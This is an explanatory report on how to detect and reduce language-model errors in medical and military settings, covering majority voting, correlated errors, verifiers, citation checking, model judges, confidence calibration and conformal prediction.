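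Step-by-step reasoning may make it harder for a vote to correct errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that on open-ended questions, models gave only 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning switched on as with it off. When such a model is wrong, its runs are more likely to agree on the same wrong answer. After statistical correction, no scheme for giving more weight to confident answers beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, test and model.

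### Consistent but wrong answers in medicine

Workum, Volkers and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models*, asked five models 100 intensive-care exam questions, ten times each, at temperature zero. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer in at least eight of the ten runs. The last column below gives their percentages as numbers of questions.

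| Model | Consistent | Share of consistent answers that were wrong | Questions consistently wrong, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 11.5% | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 18.5% | 17 |
| Mistral Large | 100% | 19.0% | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 23.7% | 22 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74% | 32.4% | 24 |

A vote over the ten repetitions would have returned every one of these wrong answers. All five models are now outdated, and the exact rates should be read with some caution. GPT-4o got fewer than 7% of the full set of 1,181 questions wrong, so the 100 repeated questions were probably harder than average.

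Gemma 2, the small model that was highly consistent but inaccurate on reworded clinical questions, is a more extreme case. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, found that it gave the same answer to all five wordings of 127 out of 200 medical licensing questions, and that 77 of those answers were wrong. Its unanimous answers were right only 39% of the time, about the same as its overall accuracy of 40%, so agreement did not make an answer more likely to be correct.

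In the same data, for the four models trained to follow instructions, the majority answer across wordings was between 0.5 points less accurate and 3.5 points more accurate than the answer to the original wording. These models have only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may well behave differently.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but used "self-consistency" in a different sense. They asked a model to produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then asked the same model whether its output had that property. The score was how often the two steps agreed, corrected for chance.

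Across ten models, those with higher self-consistency scores reproduced more of the clinical mistakes in a physician-validated set. After adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions, the odds of reproducing a mistake were about three times as high at perfect self-consistency as at chance level. But a model's self-consistency on a particular concept did not predict whether it would make mistakes on that concept.

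This is weak evidence about voting, because the study did not count repeated answers to the same question. The study is also observational and covers only ten models, and its result depends heavily on one of its 12 consistency tests. A model that tends to approve whatever it sees would also score well, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say that separating this tendency from real consistency needs more work. Still, the result does not support choosing a clinical model because it is consistent.

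### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several companies should help if their errors are unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether they are in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using existing answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

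Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a plausible wrong option misleads every model, but it affects a vote the same way whatever the cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

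Copies of one model are even less independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of their missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. These figures imply that when one agent failed, the other failed at least 90% of the time. Using models from different vendors weakened the link but did not remove it. Pan and colleagues warn that such joint failures invalidate the usual engineering shortcut of multiplying the reliabilities of separate components.

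A vote among models can only return an answer that at least one of them gave, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this limit for up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Task | Questions every model got wrong | Ceiling for any vote | Best single model |
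|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 17 of 330 | 94.8% | 83.6% |
| Hard programming problems | 5 of 63 | 92.1% | 82.5% |
| Graduate science, free response | 10 of 79 | 87.3% | 77% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | about 100% | 84.6% |

The science rows come from the same benchmark. Chen gave the models the same 79 questions in multiple-choice and free-response formats, and only the free-response version had questions that every model got wrong. When there are options to choose from, at least one model in a large group will usually pick the right one. Medical exams mostly use multiple choice, while patients ask open questions, so exam results probably understate how often all the models would be wrong together in a clinic. However, the counts of joint failures are small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

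Actual votes scored well below these ceilings. Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best model. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points lower on a hard test and 2 points lower on an easier one, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. When Chen used models of similar quality, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On competition maths, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

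A formula in *Odds Law* helps explain why the gains are so modest. If the errors of any two voters have correlation γ, then n voters are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between samples of one model and 0.42 between different models. Three samples are then equivalent to about 1.2 independent voters, three different models to about 1.6, and any number of such models to at most 2.4. The formula is only a rough guide to the worst cases because, as Chen proves, correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails together. Chen found that the maths models all failed together about 2.5 times as often as a standard calculation from those correlations predicted.

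### The precedent in classical software

Engineers faced the same problem with human-written programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Of the 27 versions, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the million tests, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests,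 about ten times as many as would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently.

The shared faults came from difficult parts of the problem. For example, several programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, but forgot that the angle can be zero as well as 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that it was useless. They also warned that other programs might give different results.

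Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the same specification and accepted 48 programs, written by agents from several vendors in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

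Voting still helped. Across all possible trios, the average number of failures per million was 131, compared with 387 for single programs, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and almost any vote would have overruled it. Voting did little to reduce the errors that programs had in common. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419 per million, because that part of the range consists of programs with the shared mistake.

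### When a vote is worth its cost

Five answers cost about five times as much as one. If the model produces them at the same time, the delay is the time taken by the slowest run plus the time to count the votes. Running them one after another takes longer but saves money, because the runs can stop once one answer has three votes. If each run has an 80% chance of being right, a yes-or-no question needs 3.6 runs on average, and the result is the same as with all five. Loo cites earlier work in which stopping early cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 7.9 with almost no loss of accuracy.

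Voting among very few answers can raise the cost without improving accuracy. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), taking three samples roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy slightly on one test and by 2.5 points on another. According to the paper, a reliable gain often takes 10 to 40 samples. That many is probably practical for a clinic's discharge summary, which can wait a minute, but less so for a live conversation.

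The best way to decide whether to use a vote is to test it on questions with known answers. A vote will help if the right answer is usually the most common one on questions where runs disagree. If most errors recur in every run, the money is better spent on a stronger model or on checking answers against a source. A vote among several models should also beat the best single model in the test, and Chen's results suggest it often won't.

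A simple majority is also not always the right rule. Suppose a triage model recognises an emergency in 80% of runs and raises a false alarm in 10%, with independent errors. A majority of five catches 94% of emergencies and raises false alarms on about 1% of other cases. Escalating if any of the five runs flags an emergency catches over 99.9%, but raises false alarms on 41%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) compared such rules using 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models, weighting each kind of error by its seriousness. Choosing the number of votes needed according to these weights, and allowing for shared errors, reduced the weighted total of errors by about 16% compared with a simple majority.

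Disagreement among the answers can also be a reason to send a case to a person. This catches only errors that vary from run to run, and it can create a lot of work. If each of five runs has an independent 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, they will disagree in 67% of cases.

Without an answer key, nobody can test whether voting helps. A vote also discards minority answers, so showing a military planning staff all the different answers is probably more useful than reporting only the winner.

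## How can an answer be checked before anyone acts on it?

A verifier is any separate check on an answer before someone uses it, such as a dose calculator, a comparison with source documents or a second model. Checks on narrow questions can give the strongest guarantees. A calculator can prove that a dose is above the limit, but a second model's assessment of the whole answer may be wrong. Almost all of these checks test what is in the answer, so they rarely catch omissions.

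| Check | What it takes in | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or calculator | Specific values, such as drug, dose and weight | That the values satisfy or break the rule | Wrong inputs, and anything without a rule |
| Formal policy check | A policy and an answer, both translated into logic | That the answer follows from the policy or contradicts it | Bad translations, vague terms, errors in the policy |
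| Comparison with sources | The answer and the passages it cites | That a quotation appears in the source | Outdated or incomplete sources |
| Review by another model | The question, the answer and some instructions | Nothing with certainty | Errors that both models make |

### How many errors a verifier removes

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A verifier stops 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. A person then reviews the 125 stopped answers (12.5% of the total), of which 80 are wrong and 45 are right. Of the 875 answers the verifier releases, 20 (about 2.3%) are wrong.

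In general, let e be the share of answers that are wrong, d the share of wrong answers that the verifier stops, and f the share of right answers that it stops. The error rate among released answers is then

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

The result depends heavily on d. If the verifier has the same weaknesses as the model and stops only 30% of wrong answers, 70 of the 925 answers it releases are wrong, or 7.6%. It also sends only 7.5% of cases to review instead of 12.5%, so a manager who looks only at workload might prefer it. Testers have to measure d on mistakes the model actually makes, because a verifier that catches every planted error may still miss the model's own errors, which are usually more plausible.

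As the model improves, a larger share of the answers the verifier stops are right. If only 1% of answers are wrong, a verifier that still catches 80% of wrong answers and stops 5% of right ones cuts the error rate among released answers to 0.2%, but about 86% of the answers it stops are right. To keep the workload reasonable, a better model needs a verifier with fewer false alarms.

### Fixed rules and calculators

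A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same values. A hospital's interaction checker, for instance, looks up every pair of a patient's drugs in a list of dangerous combinations. For ten drugs, it checks all 45 pairs every time, but it can't warn about a herbal remedy that nobody recorded.

A calculator can check an answer reliably only if its inputs are correct. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates kidney function in millilitres per minute as (140 − age) × weight in kilograms / (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women. Creatinine is a waste product in the blood, measured here in milligrams per decilitre. For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2, the result is 29.5, so a rule that forbids a certain drug below 30 would block the prescription. If someone had entered her weight of 110 pounds as 110 kg, the result would be 65 and the rule would allow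 it.

Military coordinates need several checks. Baghdad lies at about 33.3° north and 44.4° east. If a model swaps the two numbers, the point lands in the Black Sea off Crimea. A range check would miss the error because both numbers are still valid, but a check that the point lies inside the area of operations would catch it. Neither check can confirm that the point marks the building the staff officer meant.

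Rules also need values that software can read. If a model writes "one tablet twice a day", something has to convert that to milligrams before software can check it against a dose limit. If a second language model does the conversion, the guarantee covers only the values it extracted, which may differ from those in the answer. Requiring the original model to fill in separate fields for drug, dose, unit and frequency avoids most of this problem.

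### Formal checks against a written policy

Some policies combine too many conditions to be written as a list of separate limits. In these cases, a formal check translates the policy and the answer into logical statements and gives them to a solver, a program that determines whether the statements can all be true together.

A clinic's policy might be that every patient over 40 who coughs up blood without a known cause gets an urgent referral. Suppose a model recommends a routine appointment for a 52-year-old with that symptom. The solver finds that the recommendation contradicts the policy, and it can list the conflicting conditions. If the record doesn't give the patient's age, the solver finds that either recommendation could comply, so the clinic knows to ask for it. The solver can also find contradictory rules in the policy before any patient is involved.

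However, the proof applies only to the translation into formal logic. If "over 40 and coughing up blood" is translated as "over 40 or coughing up blood", the solver will enforce the wrong rule. Language models often translate the policy because few organisations have staff who can write formal logic, so someone who knows the policy should check the translation once, and again after each change. Each answer also has to be translated, which can introduce new errors.

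Vague terms are harder to check formally. A solver can check whether an officer of the required rank approved a document's release, but it can't determine whether a driver approaching a checkpoint showed "hostile intent". Someone has to supply that judgement as an input, which the solver then treats as fact. In both medicine and defence, formal checks therefore suit eligibility, approvals and referral rules much better than decisions that depend on interpretation.

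### Retrieval-augmented generation

Most medical questions have no rule or formal policy that settles them, so developers compare answers with documents instead. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model searches a chosen set of documents and bases its answer on what it finds. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common set-up, which works like this:

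1. Someone chooses the documents, and software divides them into short passages.
2. The software converts each passage into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. It converts the user's question into a vector too, and finds the passages whose vectors are closest.
4. It adds those passages to the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
5. The model writes the answer.

The documents given to a model can be newer than its training data, and a hospital can replace a guideline without retraining the model. Supplying guidelines seems to help. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies of models advising on cancer treatment, the job of a hospital's tumour board. Claude 2 scored 89% with access to cancer guidelines and 86% without. The review calls such gains substantial, but this one is only three percentage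 points, on a model from 2023.

Retrieval may return the wrong passage, since a paragraph on children's doses is close in meaning to one on adults' doses. Dividing a document can also separate a recommendation from the exception in the next paragraph. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose sections by reading short summaries. It found the right section more often than vector or keyword search did, while returning fewer sections.

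The passage may also come from **a superseded guideline or manual**. In a small test reported in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's references dated from 2021 and 2022. DeepSeek-R1 cited the newest sources, but one of its references did not exist. Choosing the documents in advance rules out invented sources, but someone still has to remove old editions. The collection used by Zhang and colleagues contains a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol, which overlap in subject. An accurate quotation from the older one would pass every check in their study, even if the newer one had changed the advice.

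When the search finds nothing useful, the model may answer from its training anyway. *MedTrust-RAG* (2025) instructs the model to say instead that it found insufficient evidence. This prevents unsupported answers, provided the model recognises when the evidence is insufficient.

### Whether citations support the claims

A citation can look convincing and still be useless. A working link shows only that the source exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates that question from two others: whether the source supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation.

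Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested whether the sources a model cites support its answers. Their program, SourceCheckup, divides each answer into statements and checks them against the cited sources. They ran it on seven models and 800 common medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something the cited sources did not fully support. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

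Those last two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time, far less than the roughly 50% that Wu and colleagues found.

Zhang and colleagues set 14 newer models a stricter task. The models had to answer 222 questions about four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A reader could then check a claim without opening the guideline. The researchers checked whether each claim had a citation, used simple text matching to check whether the quotation appeared in the cited section, and had a language model judge whether the quotation supported every detail of the claim.

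| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Supported after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most models could quote accurately, but their quotations often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, advised counselling a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but attached a quotation that gave the dose and not the timing. Unsupported details like this were by far the most common fault. Claude scored lower than GPT-5.4. Its sentences were longer and so had more details to support, but it also scored lower when the researchers compared sentences of similar length.

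For the last column, a model searched the sections each system had read for evidence missing from its quotations, which raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The low figures therefore do not mean that most of Claude's claims were false or invented. The last column is also the fairer comparison with SourceCheckup, which checked claims against whole sources. By that measure, the stronger models left roughly 7% to 15% of claims unsupported, compared with about 30% for GPT-4o. However, the later test was easier in one respect, because the researchers generated every question from a guideline section that contained the answer.

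Better instructions narrow the gap. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues explicitly told them to quote support for every point in a sentence, but none closed the gap. Training may also help smaller models. *VerifAI* (2026), which describes an open-source search engine for biomedical questions that automatically checks each claim, found that small models trained for the task could match or beat much larger ones at formatting citations.

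The text-matching step uses a fixed rule, which rejected 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations because they did not match the source. However, the rule accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, and the omitted words could include a "not" or an exception. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a fully supported claim can still be clinically wrong, incomplete or unsafe.

### Connecting GenAI.mil to departmental data

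The Pentagon is using retrieval for the same purpose. Staff can upload documents to GenAI.mil and ask questions about them, or have it search the web (CDO Magazine, *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations*, 2026). In June 2026 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office announced that it was moving its search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the platform (*CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil*, 2026).

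The more ambitious step is to connect the model to the War Data Platform, which combines records on logistics, finance, personnel and readiness. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), written for technical staff, explains that a model given a military standard can list the materials the standard requires. If the model is also connected to the platform, it can add what the department has paid for the item and how often parts have failed. It can query only data the user has permission to see. Olness describes the connection as already under way on the unclassified network, but labels several examples as a vision, including a system that would detect failing parts and trigger a review of the relevant standard.

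Retrieval puts the text of the uploaded documents in front of the model, but the model can still add things from its training. In the guideline tests, some claims had no support anywhere in the retrieved sections. Olness's slides, which an AI tool helped to draft, therefore go too far in stating that retrieval restricts the model to the documents' text. Olness gives users sounder advice, which is to search the original document for the cited text, check data summaries against the raw records, and have a colleague review the analysis. Olness also warns about false correlations. A model might attribute a part's failures to a military standard when the cause was a problem with the supplier, and every figure in its answer could still match the database.

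A grounded answer is only as reliable as the records it draws on. The War Data Platform uses more than 700 data sources, and Accenture Federal Services won a contract worth up to $821 million over five years to integrate them. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who accused the Department of War of repeating the approach that had failed with the platform's predecessor, Advana. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, called the platform "quite successful" and said it had taken in dozens of new data feeds during a recent operation. The department's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), the memorandum that created the platform, acknowledges that six years of growth had left Advana with a complex architecture.

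If a stock record lists 400 shells and the depot holds 300, a model that answers "400" is wrong but will pass any comparison with the database. Financial records give the clearest view of data quality because auditors test them. The Pentagon has failed eight attempts at a clean audit of its accounts as a whole. *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, said in November 2026 that replacing or repairing all the old systems within two years was not feasible. Staff are instead copying the old systems' data into the War Data Platform and validating it there. About 56% of the department's assets now have clean audit opinions, a majority for the first time.

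### Models as judges

A second language model, called a judge, can assess things that no rule covers, such as whether an explanation makes sense or a passage supports a claim. How well judges agree with experts depends heavily on the task.

Researchers often report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians and GPT-5.5 judged whether the cited evidence supported 300 medical claims. The model agreed with the physicians on 91.3% of the claims. Raters who used each label as often as these did would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so kappa was 0.82. Zhang and colleagues found kappas of 0.81 and 0.86 between their judge and two human annotators, although both annotators co-wrote the study and labelled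 only 70 cases.

Most of the disagreements between physicians and GPT-5.5 in *MedAgent-R1* concerned small inferences. One claim was that a patient with a kidney function score of 72 needed no dose adjustment, based on evidence that only advised against the drug below 30. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. GPT-5.5's stricter reading of the text was arguably correct, since a drug that is not recommended below 30 may still need a lower dose at 50. But a clinic that used GPT-5.5 to check answers would have to review some that its doctors consider fine.

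Judges agree much less when they rate something broad. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five open models score 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including misinformation, loss of privacy and psychological harm. Gemma 3's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average. Qwen2.5-Coder's scores for misinformation were only 0.4 times the average, so it would have made a poor sole judge of medical facts. *No-Harm-Jury* also cites a study by Nasser in which agreement between judges was 0.042 on a scale similar to kappa's, hardly better than chance, although each judge was consistent with itself.

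Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa took the median of the five scores so that one or two extreme judges could not decide the result. An answer counted as critical if any median reached 0.4. The panel flagged 13.4% of answers to US medical licensing questions and 2.9% of answers to questions about research papers. Ministral-14B wrote all the answers and also sat on the panel, where it was among the judges whose scores were most often the median. Earlier research they cite found that judges tend to favour their own output, so an independent panel might have flagged more answers.

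A panel of judges can outperform a single judge. Verga and colleagues, whose work is also cited in *No-Harm-Jury*, found that a varied panel of smaller models did better than one large judge on six datasets, at a seventh of the cost. Suppose three judges each stop 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and their errors are independent. A majority of them would stop about 90% of wrong answers and 0.7% of right ones. If the model being checked is wrong 10% of the time, replacing one judge with this panel would cut the share of released answers that are wrong from 2.3% to about 1.2%, and the share of cases sent to review from 12.5% to 9.6%.

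Judges from different companies still share many errors, as voting models do, so combining them will help less than it would if their errors were independent. A different kind of check, such as a dose calculator, would probably help more than a fourth judge because its errors have different causes.

### Finding what an answer leaves out

Fact-checking examines the claims in an answer, so it can miss what the answer leaves out. A discharge summary might correctly tell a patient to start a blood thinner but fail to tell them to stop taking aspirin. Every sentence in it may be true and well supported, and the verifier has no sentence about aspirin to check. This gap is serious because omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM, a test of medical advice that Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa describe.

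Scoring the share of supported claims can favour models that write less. In the guideline tests, 92.8% of GPT-5-mini's claims were supported after the second search, compared with 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's. But Claude made more claims, and 560 of them were supported, compared with 527 of GPT-5-mini's. Neither the percentage nor the total shows whether the answers included everything a patient needed.

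To find an omission, a verifier needs a list of what should be there, drawn up without looking at the answer. For a discharge summary, the list might require allergies, new drugs, stopped drugs, pending test results and warning signs. A fixed rule can then detect an empty field with certainty. Armed forces already write orders this way. The standard five-paragraph order covers the situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal, so a missing paragraph is obvious.

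However, a model may write "none" under allergies without having looked, so the entry needs its own check against the patient's record. When the conditions to check depend on the case, a system can build the list of them from a guideline. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a system that turns a guideline into a checklist and then compares a patient's record with each item separately. Medical experts confirm the choice of guideline, because the model was poor at suggesting the right one.

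A checklist covers only what its writers expected. It works well for a common illness with an established guideline, but less well for a patient with three illnesses whose treatments conflict. Similarly, a required field for "enemy reserves" ensures that a military plan mentions them, but no checklist can include a threat that nobody has thought of.

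## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Software can identify a model's likely errors to some extent by attaching a confidence score to each answer. Many errors get low scores, so a hospital can send low-scoring cases to a person. But this misses errors that a model makes with high confidence, and several leading models still guess on half or more of the factual questions they can't answer correctly.

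### Measuring a confidence score

A good confidence score is calibrated (it matches the actual rate of correct answers) and discriminating (it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones). In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, p is the confidence (from 0 to 1) in an answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures calibration. Software groups answers with similar confidence and finds the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers. It then averages the gaps, weighted by group size: ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share right − average confidence|, where n is the number of answers in a group. Perfect calibration gives 0.
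- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and chance gives 0.5.
- **The Brier score** is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, and depends on both properties. Lower is better.

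Suppose three models each answer 1,000 questions and get 120 wrong. The first states 88% confidence in every answer. It is right 88% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which answers to trust. Each of the other two is less confident about 300 of its answers, which include 90 of its 120 errors.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
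| 88% on all 1,000 answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.106 |
| 70% on 300 answers, 95.7% on 700 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.092 |
| 90% on 300 answers, 99% on 700 | 0.083 | 0.76 | 0.104 |

The third model is overconfident, but its scores rank the answers as well as the second model's do. Testers can correct its scores by running it on questions with known answers, then replacing scores of 90% with 70% and scores of 99% with 95.7%. This step, called recalibration, can't help the first model, because identical scores don't show which answers are wrong. The first and third models have nearly the same Brier score, so buyers should ask for the AUROC as well.

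### Passing the least confident answers to a person

Abstention means the system declines to answer, or passes the case to a person, when its confidence is too low. If a clinic sends the second model's 300 least confident answers to a clinician who corrects every error, that removes 90 of the 120 errors. The other 30 are among the 700 answers the clinic keeps, so the error rate falls from 12% to 4.3%. With the first model, the clinic could only pick 300 answers at random, which would remove about 36 errors and leave the rate at 12%.

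The clinician also has to review 210 correct answers. This rule stops 75% of wrong answers and 24% of right ones, in the terms used earlier for verifiers. A lower threshold would save time but let more errors through. The 30 errors that the rule misses all have high confidence scores, so staff who see the scores are probably less likely to question them.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The model generates its reply the same way it generates any other text, so the confidence it states may not match how often it is right.

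Software can also estimate confidence from the probabilities that the model computes while writing. If the model gives the letter B a probability of 80% on a multiple-choice question, that can serve as its confidence in option B. This works less well for free text, because the probability of an answer is split among its different wordings. A model might start its answer with "heart attack" 40% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 30% of the time, although its total for that diagnosis is 70%. Users of closed models depend on the vendor to reveal these probabilities.

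Later training can make the probabilities a model assigns to its answers less reliable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding some answers over others.

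Recalibration can repair much of this damage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for recalibrated probabilities. The comparison favours the probabilities because recalibration is designed to reduce this error. Stated confidence still helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities, so combining the two may work better than either alone.

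Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure the share of answers that agree. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues developed this idea for free text as semantic entropy. Software samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, using a language model to judge whether two answers imply each other. It then calculates H = −Σ s ln s, where s is the share of answers in each group. If ten differently worded answers all name a blood clot in the lung, H is 0. If six name a clot, three name pneumonia and one names heart failure, H is about 0.90.

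Like voting, semantic entropy misses mistakes that the model repeats every time, and each extra sample adds to the cost.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity, meaning the numbers its network computes, to predict whether an answer is right. Researchers train it on activity recorded while the model answers questions with known answers. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that internal activity contains signals of whether an answer is right. However, a probe requires access to the inside of the model, and one trained on exam questions may not work on real patients' messages.

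### Confidence on medical questions

Older models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their errors. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 multiple-choice questions from specialist licensing exams, each in three wordings. The models had to divide 100% confidence among the four options. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The table shows results for five of the models.

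| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

The less accurate models were generally more confident. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was under six points for every model, and Qwen2-7B was significantly more confident when it was wrong. GPT-4o had one of the larger gaps, but its AUROC would be only about 0.60 if its confidence scores followed bell curves with the spreads in the study.

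The two most accurate models were underconfident on average, although Omar and colleagues discuss the results mainly as overconfidence. GPT-4o answered 73.8% of questions correctly but stated an average confidence of 63%. Recalibration could correct that average, but it would not make the confidence scores much better at identifying wrong answers.

For models of that period, agreement between a model's sampled answers to the same open-ended patient case usually separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than stated confidence or word probabilities did. Most of the methods worked better for diagnosis than for choosing a treatment, perhaps because several treatments can be reasonable for one patient.

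All these models are now out of date, but Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had not consistently improved in the newer models they tested. A clinic should therefore measure the AUROC of its own system on its own cases before relying on a confidence threshold.

### Conformal prediction

With a method called conformal prediction, a system can list several possible answers instead of giving one answer with a score, and guarantee how often the list will contain the right one. A hospital could, for example, require the list to include the right diagnosis for at least 90% of patients.

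1. The hospital collects 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. For each case, software calculates 1 minus the model's confidence in the right diagnosis. A high number means that the model gave the right diagnosis little weight.
3. The software sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose number is at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with at least 15% confidence.

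The right diagnosis for the new patient also has such a number. If the patient is like the earlier 99, that number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with n past cases and an allowed error rate α, the cut-off is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest number, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The list then contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α.

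This coverage guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. A poor model produces longer lists, though, and a list of nine diagnoses may not help a doctor much. The guarantee is also only an average across all patients. If 90% of patients have common illnesses and the list includes the correct diagnosis for 94% of them, it can include it for only 54% of the rest and still reach 90% overall. For the same reason, a clinic can't assume that 90% of lists with only one diagnosis are correct.

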